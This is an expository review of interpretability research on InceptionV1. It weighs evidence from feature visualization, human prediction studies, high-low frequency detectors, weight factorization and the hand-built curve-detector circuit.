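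The second premise is not quite true, because regularization also shapes the image. A penalty on fine detail removes detail that would have excited the neuron. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also says that some patterns in its images probably lie outside the area that effectively influences the neuron, which is hard to reconcile with the statement about every pixel. These problems barely affect the conclusion, since anyone can run the finished image through the network and measure the activation, but they make it harder to know which parts of the image matter. The images for curve detectors contain a curve, contrasting colors on its two sides and short perpendicular lines, and the optimization doesn't measure how much each contributes.

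People can draw three different conclusions from such an image:

- This pattern can make the neuron fire.
- This pattern is what makes the neuron fire on ordinary photographs.
- Nothing else makes the neuron fire.

The argument supports only the claim that the pattern can make the neuron fire. Because the process uses no photographs, it avoids some misleading correlations, but the result gives no direct information about which photographs excite the neuron.

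Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár that shows the difference between what most excites a neuron and what it detects. A hypothetical neuron detects static, in which each pixel varies randomly around mid-gray. Its activation is higher the more probable an image is as a sample of static. The optimal image is then a plain gray square, because mid-gray is the most probable value for every pixel. But real samples of static almost never look like a gray square, because some of their many pixels come out lighter or darker. The square excites the neuron, yet someone who saw only the square would not guess that the neuron detects static.

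Gradient ascent also can't show that nothing else excites the neuron, because it climbs toward only one peak. The diversity term helps mainly when a second pattern excites the neuron about as strongly as the first. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, mention the criticism that the method could miss a feature that drives a neuron to only 70% of its maximum.

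Dataset examples show how a neuron responds to photographs, which feature visualization alone does not. If the photographs that excite a neuron most contain the same pattern as its optimized image, the pattern probably matters in practice. The photographs may also contain a second subject that the optimization missed. Olah and colleagues considered the two methods together "already quite a strong argument", and each makes up for a weakness in the other.

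Someone still has to look at both sets of images and decide whether they show the same thing. Leavitt and Morcos warned that a vivid image can make people feel they understand a neuron whether or not the image represents it faithfully. They compared judging such images by eye to taking a Rorschach test, because researchers may see what they already believe. They wanted researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses and run controlled experiments with people.

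### Whether people can predict a neuron's response

Borowski and colleagues showed participants nine optimized images that strongly activated a neuron in InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very little. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the neuron more. In another condition, the reference images were also photographs.

In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They were also almost four seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the figures were 72% and 91%, and participants who knew this kind of network did no better than the others. Optimized images therefore help people predict what a neuron does on photographs, but a handful of photographs helps them more.

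The researchers also compared randomly chosen neurons with ones selected for being easy to interpret. The selected neurons gave only slightly better results, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the suspicion that published visualizations work only because researchers picked the best ones.

The task has two limitations as a test of the causal argument. Participants could succeed by matching one clock with another even if the neuron detects curves, so a high score could reflect correlations as well as causes. A low score with optimized images could mean that people find the images hard to read, not that the images misrepresent the neuron. Some participants said they found the optimized images exhausting to understand.

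In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested people's understanding of causes more directly, again on InceptionV1. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a neuron and covered part of each with a 90-by-90-pixel square. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose which copy excited the neuron more. Someone who knows what causes the neuron to fire should be able to tell which square hides that cause.

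Optimized images gave participants no clear advantage over photographs, even though their supposed benefit is that they isolate the cause. With 50 people in each condition, participants scored about 68% with optimized images, 66% to 67% with photographs and other kinds of reference image, and 60% with no reference images. Someone who knew nothing about the neuron could have scored 63% by always choosing the copy that left the main object visible. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the participants.

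A large square is imprecise because it can hide several things at once or cover only part of the relevant area. Results also varied a lot between neurons. The task was easy for a few, but results for most were close to chance or just above it. The experiment sampled neurons from the 3×3 and pooling branches of InceptionV1's mixed layers, so it did not test the curve detectors of mixed3b, which are in the 5×5 branch. It is better evidence about what the method reveals for a typical neuron than about the thread's best case.

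In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues extended the original prediction task to nine networks and 767 randomly chosen neurons, with over 1,900 participants. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Optimized images helped less than photographs for every network tested with both. They helped more for a network trained to resist tiny changes to its input than for the ordinary version of that network, which suggests that the noise optimization tends to produce is part of the problem.

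The researchers then made the task harder in tests of two of the newer networks. Instead of judging photographs from the extremes of each neuron's activations, participants judged photographs from less extreme levels, starting at the 99th percentile. Even this small change sharply reduced accuracy with photographs as references, and with optimized images accuracy fell almost to chance. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so the researchers saw no sign that the less extreme photographs involved a separate kind of behavior.

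This matters because neurons such as the curve detector 3b:379 mostly fire weakly. The researchers didn't run the harder task on InceptionV1, but the result is a reason to doubt that an image of a neuron's strongest response shows how it usually behaves.

### What happens inside the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested feature visualization without relying on people to interpret the images. They used neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Each corresponds to one category, so there is little dispute about what it should detect. If an optimized image for a category of cat shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate many of the same earlier neurons as photographs of cats do.

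One study compared the activations that optimized images and photographs produced in each layer and scored their similarity. A score of 1 meant that an optimized image and a photograph of its category were as similar as two photographs of that category, and 0 meant that they were only as similar as photographs of different categories. The score was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The optimized images and the photographs activated the same final neuron, but largely through different earlier neurons.

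Some of this difference could be superficial, since optimized images have strange colors and lack ordinary backgrounds. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the earliest layers might differ for such reasons, but argue that layers responding to parts of objects should not. The difference is a serious problem for visualizations of neurons late in the network. The result applies less clearly to curve detectors, which have only a few layers before them.

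The researchers also altered networks to see how far an optimized image could depart from a neuron's normal behavior. In one modified InceptionV1, the last-layer neurons responded to photographs almost as before, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, but their optimized images showed unrelated subjects. This shows that a network can classify photographs normally while its feature visualizations are completely misleading. It doesn't show that the thread's visualizations are wrong, because nobody had tampered with the network it studied.

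Geirhos and colleagues supported this with a proof. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and someone knows exactly which images produce the minimum and the maximum. They could guess 0.5 for every other image and never be wrong by more than 0.5. The researchers proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error. Two functions of a single input show why. One rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the other stays close to 0 for nearly the whole range and then rises sharply to 1 at the end. Both have their minimum and maximum in the same places, but their values in between are very different.

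The proof rules out a guarantee by considering the worst case, but real neurons may usually behave more predictably than that. It also assumes that the person knows only the two extremes of a neuron's responses, and each additional response measured rules out some of the alternatives.

### When several methods agree

The circuits researchers' best reply is that their case doesn't depend on any single method. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, the 2017 article conceded that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The group that studied curve detectors argued that if every way of examining a neuron leads to the same answer, researchers are unlikely to be missing something big. Geirhos and colleagues give compatible advice, recommending that researchers use feature visualization to explore, not to confirm, and always combine it with other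 methods.

Agreement between methods is most convincing when they would fail for different reasons. This is largely true for the curve detectors, because the tests with drawn curves and angles depend neither on the optimization used in feature visualization nor on what happens to appear together in ImageNet. Even without feature visualizations, there would still be strong evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire. Researchers also tested the high-low frequency detectors with synthetic images.

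The reply is weaker for neurons deep in the network, because a dog's head is much harder to draw in a controlled way than an arc. Olah and colleagues mention test images made from a 3D model of a dog's head only in passing. They rely more on evidence from circuits, which they describe as easy to apply even to abstract features. But researchers often use optimized images and dataset examples to learn what the earlier neurons in a circuit detect. If they misread those images, they will also misread the weights, so the circuit is not a fully independent check.

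Editing the weights, as Olah and colleagues proposed, is a stricter test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes up Leavitt and Morcos's criticism and finds that research on causes and mechanisms seems to come closer to their standard, though the hypotheses in that research are only weakly to moderately falsifiable. It argues that claims meant to help debug a network need a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for failure. An optimized image and a set of matching photographs provide none of these on their own.

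The group still thought that this pair of methods was usually enough to understand the basics of a family of neurons at a glance. The experiments with randomly chosen neurons partly support this. Borowski and colleagues found that people predicted extreme responses reasonably well in most layers of InceptionV1, including late ones. But if people perform near chance on less extreme photographs in InceptionV1, as they did in other networks, they would learn little about most of a neuron's firings from a quick look at its images.

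## Unexpected features: the high-low frequency detectors

A family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a, about 6% of the layer, responds to something the group had not expected to find. These neurons are the group's best reply to the suspicion that researchers find curves and snouts inside a network because they look for them. If that were so, neurons that do something less familiar would go unnoticed or be put in the closest familiar category. The curve detectors can't settle the matter, because most people would expect a network that recognizes objects to detect curves, and neuroscientists had already found curve-detecting cells in animals.

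These neurons respond to changes in spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. The simplest pattern is a set of stripes whose brightness at position x follows

cos(2πx / λ),

where λ is the wavelength, the distance from one bright stripe to the next. The frequency is 1/λ, so stripes 4 pixels apart have ten times the frequency of stripes 40 pixels apart. A photograph mixes many frequencies. Fur, gravel and small print contain a lot of high frequencies, while a clear sky contains mostly low ones. So does a background that is out of focus, because blur averages neighboring points together and flattens fine stripes long before it affects broad ones.

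Each of the fifteen neurons fires when one side of its window contains fine texture and the other side is smooth or blurred. The fine side has to be on the left for one neuron, at the top for another, and so on around the circle. The group named the neurons high-low frequency detectors.

### Why it matters that the group did not expect them

The group found these neurons while cataloging the early layers, not while testing a theory about blur. The catalog, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), grew out of Olah's attempt to spend at least a little time on every neuron in the network. The group admits that the high-low frequency detectors confused them at first and seemed simple only in retrospect. People are unlikely to read a category into an image before they have thought of that category, so the group probably got the idea of a frequency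 contrast from studying the neurons.

This only partly answers the suspicion. Once the group had the idea of frequency contrasts, its members could have started seeing them everywhere, so the description needed the same testing as any other. Finding one unfamiliar feature also doesn't show how many others the group missed. In mixed3b, the next layer, the same catalog lists many neurons that the group could not describe simply.

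The feature was also less of a surprise to vision scientists. A few months before *Zoom In*, Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, described very similar neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and called them blur-contrast boundary units. They connected these units to a large literature on boundaries defined by a change in texture rather than brightness. Physiologists had found neurons for such boundaries in cats in the 1990s, and *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) has since reported neurons in mice that combine a fine texture with a low-frequency pattern. The AlexNet and InceptionV1 groups had different starting points but arrived at nearly the same description, which makes it less likely that either one imagined the feature.

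Entezari and Bair's study also shows how a test can miss a feature that its designers didn't have in mind. They were looking for units that prefer blur, so they showed AlexNet 362 simple shapes at seven levels of blur and picked the units that responded most at intermediate levels. Seven units in the second layer met their strict criterion, and only one was a blur-contrast boundary unit. Such a unit prefers blur on one side and sharp detail on the other. Blurring the whole shape raises one part of its response and lowers the other, so the total may never peak at an intermediate level. Entezari and Bair then inspected the photographs that most excited or suppressed each of the layer's 256 units, and judged 36 units to be mainly of this type. They acknowledged that this judgment was subjective, but without the inspection they would have missed most of these units.

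### What makes the neurons fire

For neuron 3a:136, the group generated several feature visualizations together, with the added term that rewards variety. The details varied, but every image had a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other. The group was reasonably confident that a second kind of trigger would have left some sign in the images, although this method can miss triggers that are much weaker than the main one.

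The high-frequency side of the images also came out in greens and magentas. The group suspected this was because some of the earlier neurons involved respond slightly to those colors. If so, color has some effect on the detectors.

Many of the photographs that excite 3a:136 most show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background. Examples include the lattice of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Those photographs alone would fit a detector of object boundaries. But 3a:136 also fires where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets the shiny screen, and for the text of a watermark. In some of its examples, the frequency changes without an object boundary, so the group concluded that high-low frequency detectors and boundary detectors are different.

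These cases show that the neuron doesn't need an object boundary. The group didn't report testing whether it stays inactive at a boundary between two objects with equally fine texture. The group also published only the photographs that excite 3a:136 most. These detectors have no set of hand-labeled photographs like the one for the curve detector 3b:379, so much less is known about their weak firings.

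Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, tried to separate frequency contrasts from boundaries statistically. They collected the photographs that most excite InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors and those that most excite 57 boundary and curve detectors in mixed4b. They passed both sets through a different kind of network, ResNet-18, and trained linear probes to tell the sets apart. Each probe classified photographs using a weighted sum of one layer's activations, and was right about 75% to 90% of the time, depending on the layer.

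So the two sets of photographs differ in some way that another network also represents. This is weak evidence that the difference is frequency contrast. The researchers tested the probes on only 20 photographs, so each one changes the score by five percentage points. They also used InceptionV1's neurons to select the examples. If those neurons respond slightly more to green, a probe could do well partly by detecting green.

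The cleanest evidence comes from images the researchers drew, each with a fine pattern beside a coarse one. They varied the orientation of the image and the ratio between the two frequencies to see how large the change in frequency has to be for a neuron to fire, and whether a neuron prefers the same orientation at different ratios. Each neuron clearly preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the neurons covered the full 360 degrees. The drawings contain no feathers, metal or camera blur, so a contrast in frequency is enough to make the neurons fire.

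"Low frequency" still covers several things. Entezari and Bair point out that blur and blank areas are hard to tell apart, and one of their units also seemed to respond more strongly to a change from light to dark. Testing InceptionV1's neurons on drawings with equal average brightness on both sides, and comparing a blurred pattern with an empty one, would show which of these properties they respond to. The existing evidence is enough to add a second meaningful feature in support of Claim 1, one its discoverers had not expected, but it is less informative about purity than the evidence for curve detectors.

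### How the network builds them

The network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could place earlier neurons that respond to high-frequency or low-frequency texture in any orientation on opposite sides of the window. Or it could take earlier neurons that already compare two sides and line them up along the dividing line. Both kinds of neuron exist in conv2d2, which contains neurons for high-frequency textures, neurons for low-frequency textures and a handful that respond to different textures on different sides.

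The two designs would produce different weights. If the network places simple texture neurons on opposite sides, a neuron for fine texture should excite the detector from one side of the window and inhibit it from the other. If the network lines up earlier neurons that already make the comparison, each should excite the detector along a solid stripe down the middle of the window.

The group looked at the strongest weights from conv2d2 to neuron 3a:110. Most of the conv2d2 neurons fell into two clusters. One cluster excites 3a:110 from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. The remaining high-low frequency detectors had the same arrangement at other angles, and the group was surprised to find the same two clusters each time. One cluster responds to generally high-frequency textures and the other to generally low-frequency ones. This matches the design that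 uses simple texture neurons.

Within each column of the grid, the weights are roughly in the ratio 1:2:1. The group noticed that this resembles the Sobel filter, a standard formula for finding edges by subtracting the brightness on one side from that on the other. A high-low frequency detector does something similar with texture instead of brightness.

An invented example with only two positions, left and right, shows how the arithmetic works. At each position, let L be 1 if the texture is smooth and 0 otherwise, and let H be 1 if the texture is fine and 0 otherwise. On the left, the detector gives L a weight of +1 and H a weight of −1. On the right, the weights are reversed. The output is

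max(0, L(left) − H(left) + H(right) − L(right)).

| Left | Right | Weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Fine | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Fine | Smooth | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
| Fine | Fine | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Smooth | Smooth | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the detector would still give 2 for smooth texture on the left and fine texture on the right, but it would also give 1 for an image that was smooth or fine all over. It would therefore respond to many images that contain no contrast in texture.

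### Reducing the weights to two factors

The group wanted to confirm that the two clusters were real, and to describe them more simply. It used one-sided non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simple patterns. Let W(d, p, a) be the expanded weight to detector *d* from conv2d2 neuron *a* at position *p* in the window. With two factors, the method looks for the best approximation of the form

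W(d, p, a) ≈ S₁(d, p) · C₁(a) + S₂(d, p) · C₂(a), where C₁ and C₂ are never negative.

The channel factors, C₁ and C₂, list how much each conv2d2 neuron contributes to each pattern. The spatial factors, S₁ and S₂, give the positions where each pattern excites or inhibits each detector. The method is called one-sided because only the spatial factors can be negative. The group showed the result for six detectors, which have 10,368 weights across a 3×3 window and 192 conv2d2 neurons. The factors summarize these weights with 492 numbers.

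Each channel factor is a direction in conv2d2 that combines many neurons. The five largest coefficients range from 0.93 to 0.55 in one factor and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the other, so no single neuron dominates either. Feature visualization produced a generic fine texture for one direction and a generic smooth texture for the other, so the group called them the HF-factor and the LF-factor.

A feature visualization might show only one particular fine pattern that excites the HF-factor, so the group tested both factors on images that each contained a single frequency, varying the wavelength and rotation. Both factors' responses depended mostly on frequency rather than rotation. The group then averaged over rotations to get a tuning curve for each factor, which showed that the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones.

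The spatial factors had the same arrangement that the group had already seen in the clusters. Wherever the HF-factor excites a detector, the LF-factor inhibits it by nearly the same amount, and vice versa. The group repeated the factorization with weights from conv2d1, one layer further back, and again found one factor for high frequencies and one for low.

These factors are useful evidence for the part of Claim 1 about directions. A single neuron is a direction only trivially, but the HF-factor combines neurons, responds to a property that can be described, and has a definite role in the next layer.

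### What later neurons use them for

The group ranked the neurons in mixed3b by the strength of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. The detectors also contribute to neurons for bumps, divots, textures and shapes resembling lines or curves, including 3b:365, which responds to hourglass shapes.

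The group called boundary detection by far the most important use. But eight out of 20 is less than half, and one can't judge whether that is a lot without knowing what share of all mixed3b neurons detect boundaries.

This use makes sense for a network trained on photographs. Entezari and Bair point out that photos in many ImageNet categories, such as birds and insects, tend to show a sharp subject against a blurred background, so a change in frequency is a good clue to where the subject ends. Neuron 3b:345, which detects vertical boundaries, combines this clue with edges, color contrasts and the ends of lines.

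A bird can be on either side of a boundary, and the boundary neuron 3b:345 is excited about equally by detectors that respond to fine texture on the left and detectors that respond to it on the right. Other boundary neurons show the same pattern. In 3b:314, which detects double boundaries, negative weights from the detectors lower the response when the texture changes at a place where an object should be continuous.

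At least one of the group's examples, neuron 3b:376, prefers boundaries with fur on one side, according to *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*. That study used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The method appeared to split 3b:376 into a general boundary detector and a detector of fur boundaries at the same orientation. "Boundary detector" is therefore an incomplete description of this neuron.

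The catalog of early layers calls boundary detectors the "goal" of the high-low frequency detectors, because training creates a feature only if later layers can use it. The weights show that boundary neurons receive input from these detectors, but not how much they depend on it. Researchers could test this by switching off the fifteen high-low frequency neurons and measuring how the boundary neurons' responses to photographs change.

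### How much the factorization proves

A factorization that is set to find two factors will always return two. In this case, the rule against negative channel factors also makes a second factor necessary. The two spatial factors are nearly opposite, and if S₂ were exactly −S₁, the whole sum would simplify to

S₁(d, p) · (C₁(a) − C₂(a)),

which is a single factor, "high frequency minus low frequency". The method can't use this simpler form because it contains negative coefficients. So the number two tells us nothing about the network, and the result depends on what the factors turned out to detect.

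The group answers by checking each factor separately with feature visualizations, which could have shown a jumble of unrelated patterns, and tuning curves, which could have been flat. The method doesn't always separate features cleanly. *Visualizing Weights* reports that the basic version, applied to a boundary detector, puts high-low frequency detectors facing both ways into one factor, which makes the factor hard to analyze.

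The group wrote that a large number of high-low frequency detectors "can be significantly understood" as combinations of the two factors, but did not report how much of the weights the factors account for. Percentages for one, two and three factors would help, especially if compared with the same percentages for six unrelated neurons.

InceptionV1's design may also favor this kind of split. The bottleneck between conv2d2 and mixed3a already gives the expanded weights the form of the factorization, with one term for each bottleneck neuron. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges this problem but reports similar factors in other networks that lack the bottleneck.

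The weights used in the factorization are also approximate. Those between conv2d2 and mixed3a leave out the ReLU in the bottleneck, and those from conv2d1 skip a whole layer. The group conceded that this is not a great approximation of the network's behavior, but thought it gave a reasonable idea of what would happen if the neurons in between had fired.

Approximating the network without its ReLUs can fail badly, as the two-position example shows. If x is the weighted sum, one detector outputs max(0, x) and its mirror image outputs max(0, −x). A boundary neuron that adds the two outputs gets |x|, which is 2 for a contrast in either direction and 0 for uniform texture. Without the ReLUs, it would get x + (−x), which is 0 for every image. This is why the expanded weights from conv2d2 to 3b:345 cancel out. The tuning curves avoid this problem because they record activations, so they are better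 evidence that the factors and the detectors do what the group described.

Conv2d2 neuron 181 fits the account imperfectly. It already compares textures on two sides, so if the network used it for that comparison, its weights to the detector 3a:70 should form a positive stripe down the middle. Instead, they look like those of an ordinary high-frequency neuron, with perhaps a slight positive bias overall. The group guessed that neuron 181 might respond more strongly to high frequencies, which would make its weights consistent with the account. The single-frequency drawings the group used for the two factors could test this guess.

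The case is good evidence for the existence version of Claim 2, because the two possible designs would have different weights and the strongest weights clearly matched one design. The account also explains a whole family of neurons with the same two factors, which makes it harder to invent a separate explanation for each one. However, the published study of these detectors includes neither an experiment that edits the weights nor a hand-built copy of the circuit. Olah and colleagues thought that all seven of their arguments about curve detectors, including the one based on a hand-built copy, could be adapted to this family. Such a copy would show whether the two factors are enough to reproduce the neurons' behavior or whether the many smaller weights matter too.

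## Circuits: how curve detectors are built

The group built a copy of the curve detector circuit by hand. This copy, the neurons' incoming weights and the neurons' use in later layers are all relevant to Claim 2 as well as Claim 1, because each works as an argument only if the weights make sense.

### Reading an algorithm off the weights

*Visualizing Weights* compares a neural network to a compiled computer program. Compiling keeps the program's instructions but discards its variable names, so someone reverse-engineering it has to work out what each variable stands for. In a network, the weights are the instructions and the activations are the variables. Once someone knows that an earlier neuron detects short arcs and a later one detects longer arcs, they can read from the grid of weights between them where the short arcs have to be for the later neuron to fire.

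Reading an algorithm off the weights means stating such a rule in words. The rule has to fit the grid and should also predict how the later neuron will respond to untested images.

The curve detectors in mixed3b get their main input from line detectors and from simpler curve detectors in mixed3a, which the group called early curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found a consistent pattern in the 5×5 grids between early and later curve detectors:

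- If the two neurons prefer similar orientations, strong positive weights lie along the shape of the later neuron's curve, with slightly negative or zero weights around them.
- If they prefer opposing orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

The later neuron therefore fires when early detectors find small pieces of curve, bending the right way, at each point along a longer curve. The group called these pieces "tangent curves".

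Suppose, as an invented example, that a later neuron detects arches, which are curves that bulge upward. Its weights from an early arch detector are:

```
 0  -1  -1  -1   0
-1  +2  +2  +2  -1
+2  -1  -1  -1  +2
-1   0   0   0  -1
 0   0   0   0   0
```

Its weights from an early detector of bowls, which bulge downward, are −2 in the five places where this grid has +2, and 0 elsewhere. The bias is −1.

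An arch in the right place runs through the five positive positions. If the early arch detector has an activation of 1 at each, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10, and the later neuron's output is 10 − 1 = 9. A bowl whose lowest part touches the top of that arch runs through the three positive positions in the second row and the two top corners. The early bowl detector fires at those five positions, three of which have a weight of −2, so it contributes −6. The total is −7 and the output is 0. If small arches fill the whole window, like fish scales, the positive and negative weights cancel, the total is −1, and the output is again 0.

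Real early detectors also have echoes, their weak responses to curves facing the opposite way. Suppose an echo has an activation of 0.5.

| Image | From early arch detector | From early bowl detector | Total with bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 10 | −5 | 4 | 4 |
| Bowl | 3 | −6 | −4 | 0 |
| Bowl, without the negative grid | 3 | none | 2 | 2 |

Without inhibition from the bowl detector, the echo would make the later neuron fire for bowls. Inhibition between opposing curve detectors could explain why the echoes appear in mixed3a but are gone by mixed3b.

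The real grids have finer structure that also fits the rule. When an early detector's orientation differs slightly from the later neuron's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve that better matches the early detector. A curve's direction changes along its length, so this is expected if each early detector contributes where its orientation fits. The whole pattern also rotates with the later neuron's orientation.

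### What the expanded weights leave out

All these grids show expanded weights, so they ignore the ReLU inside the bottleneck. According to *Visualizing Weights*, the group usually calculated them with gradients. They replaced every non-linear step with the closest linear one, then calculated how much the later neuron's total changes for each unit of change in an earlier neuron's activation. In a network with no non-linear steps, this rate of change equals the combined weight.

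Multiplying the weights of successive layers together can make a circuit easier to understand. Neuron 3b:208 detects black and white in the center of its window, and its strongest inputs in mixed3a are neurons that distinguish black and white from color. The expanded weights from conv2d2, one layer further back, show that these connections together detect the absence of color in the center.

The missing ReLU matters most for inhibition. Suppose a bottleneck neuron has a weight of +1 from early neuron A and −1 from early neuron B, and the curve detector has a weight of +2 from the bottleneck neuron. The expanded weights are then +2 for A and −2 for B.

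| Early neurons firing | Effect predicted by expanded weights | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A only | +2 | +2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |
| B only | −2 | 0 |

When B fires alone, the bottleneck neuron's total is −1, so it outputs zero and the curve detector receives nothing. B can cancel A's excitation, but it can't push the curve detector's total below what it is when neither neuron fires. A negative expanded weight can therefore mean either real inhibition or only the removal of some excitation.

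In the photographs, opposing curves gave 3b:379 its most negative totals, far below its average, which suggests that the inhibition is real. Researchers can also avoid the problem by calculating the gradient for a particular image with the ReLUs left in place, or by finding the largest gradient that any image can produce between two neurons.

### From edges to curves

*A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes the three earlier layers that produce the early curve detectors. Most neurons in conv2d0 detect either color contrasts or edges. The edge detectors are Gabor filters, and they almost always come in pairs with opposite weights, so one responds to a dark-to-light edge and the other to a light-to-dark edge in the same place. Each filter responds only to edges at certain positions within its window, and its partner covers some of the positions it misses.

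In conv2d1, neurons called complex Gabors add up several of these filters with similar orientations, including both members of a pair. Their response to an edge depends little on its exact position or on which side is darker. Each weight in this layer is a single number rather than a grid, because conv2d1 is a 1×1 convolution.

The convolution into conv2d2 has a 3×3 window, so the layer's neurons can detect edges in particular spatial arrangements. About a quarter of them detect lines, which are edges placed end to end. Others detect tiny curves, which are short edges at gradually changing angles. Both kinds also fire moderately for incomplete versions of their shape. For example, a line detector responds somewhat to a small curve tangent to its line. The next layer, mixed3a, combines lines and tiny curves into the early curve detectors, and mixed3b combines those into the ten neurons the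 group studied.

Two kinds of neuron in conv2d2 may explain details of how the later curve detectors behave. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Curve Detectors* that neurons preferring several nested curves help the later detectors respond to curves with a wide range of radii. Neurons that detect a line with shorter lines sticking out of it contribute to combing, the group's name for the later detectors' preference for small perpendicular lines.

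The group did not favor any one explanation for combing. Many curves in photographs have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing might also help detect fur. But it could be a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit. A curve detector has to distinguish a single curve from a texture of repeated lines, and it seems to do so partly through weak inhibition from lines parallel to its curve. In conv2d1, perpendicular lines inhibit the edge detectors. So a perpendicular line could raise a curve detector's activation by suppressing edge detectors that would otherwise have inhibited it.

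If this is right, combing need not serve a purpose of its own. It would also support the group's view that curve detectors fire weakly for other shapes as a side effect of how they detect curves, not as a second function. Researchers could test the explanation by removing the inhibition from parallel lines and checking whether combing disappears. The group thought it could probably remove combing by editing the circuit, which would have made its curve-tracing prototype more accurate.

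### What later neurons do with curves

The argument from use is that if a neuron detects curves, its output should help later neurons detect shapes that contain curves. The catalog of early layers gives examples at two stages. The early curve detectors in mixed3a feed the ten curve neurons in mixed3b and many other shape detectors there, including detectors of circles, spirals, S-shapes and curves that face away from a central point. The ten curve neurons feed mixed4a, which detects more complex shapes and is the first layer to respond to three-dimensional forms.

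Olah and colleagues report that later neurons use curve detectors as one would expect, with weights that again match the shapes involved. A circle detector, for example, has positive weights from differently oriented curve detectors at the places where those curves would form a ring. The catalog reduces the risk of cherry-picking by letting readers look up the 50 most strongly connected neurons in the layers before and after each neuron.

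On its own, this argument is weaker than the argument from the incoming weights. A circle detector would also benefit from a neuron that detected curves and, less often, something unrelated. How later neurons use a neuron therefore shows that it detects curves, but not that it detects only curves.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, tested whether a circle detector is made of separate curve detectors. They showed 90° arcs of different sizes and orientations to an AlexNet neuron that appeared to detect concentric circles. They then chose one arc that excited the neuron strongly and removed the parts of the network that contributed least to that response. The pruned network still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same orientation, but no longer to arcs at other orientations.

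They repeated this with an arc at a different orientation and got the same result. The two reduced networks shared less than a tenth of their connections, so this circle detector depends on largely separate parts of the network for each orientation, as the circuits account predicts. Right-angled corners inhibited the neuron, and the researchers found separate connections for corners at different orientations too. The experiment covers one neuron in a different network, but it tests the predicted structure by changing the network rather than inspecting its weights.

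### The handwritten copy

A description of a circuit can seem complete and still leave out something essential, so the group tested its description of the curve circuit by building a network from it. It called this a "cleanroom" reimplementation, a software term for writing a program from a description without looking at the original code. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah said that the copy had hundreds of neurons in five layers and that a small Python program filled in the weights. The copy has around 50,000 parameters.

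Like the original, the copy builds lines and early curves from edges, then full curves from those. The group then showed drawn curves to both networks. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial curve neurons, whose weights were not adjusted by training, approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

This is strong evidence because the rule behind the weights is simple. A person chose them from a description, and a short program could fill them in because most are rotated copies of a few patterns. Training 50,000 parameters to imitate the curve detectors would have revealed little, even if the match was close, because training can find weights that nobody understands. If the description had left out an essential step, the resulting neurons would probably have fired for the wrong curves or for none.

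The result shows that the described algorithm can produce similar responses to simple drawn curves. It doesn't show by itself that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm, because different methods can give the same answers on a limited set of images. For example, a method that measured the angles at the two ends of a line might also respond correctly to clean arcs. The incoming weights are the reason to think that InceptionV1 works like the copy, so both pieces of evidence are needed.

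A copy that works on the first try is better evidence for the description behind it than one corrected until it matched. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that researchers who find circuits by hand usually go through repeated rounds of guessing, testing and revising, but publish only the final interpretation.

The natural curve detectors work largely regardless of color and texture, but the artificial ones do not, so something in the original weights that the copy lacks must produce this robustness. *Curve Circuits* credits Cammarata with studying how shape neurons gradually incorporate neurons for texture and for "cosmetic" properties, so the group knew that the natural circuit included more than lines and curves. Because the copy lacks these other parts, it explains how the network detects a clean arc better than it explains how the network finds a curve in a photograph,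 which is the harder problem.

A stricter test would be to replace InceptionV1's natural curve detectors with the artificial ones, so that later layers had to work with the artificial neurons' responses to real photographs. Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says in *An extremely opinionated annotated list of my favourite mechanistic interpretability papers* that the group did make this substitution and compare performance. He calls the work on curves a gold standard for interpretability.

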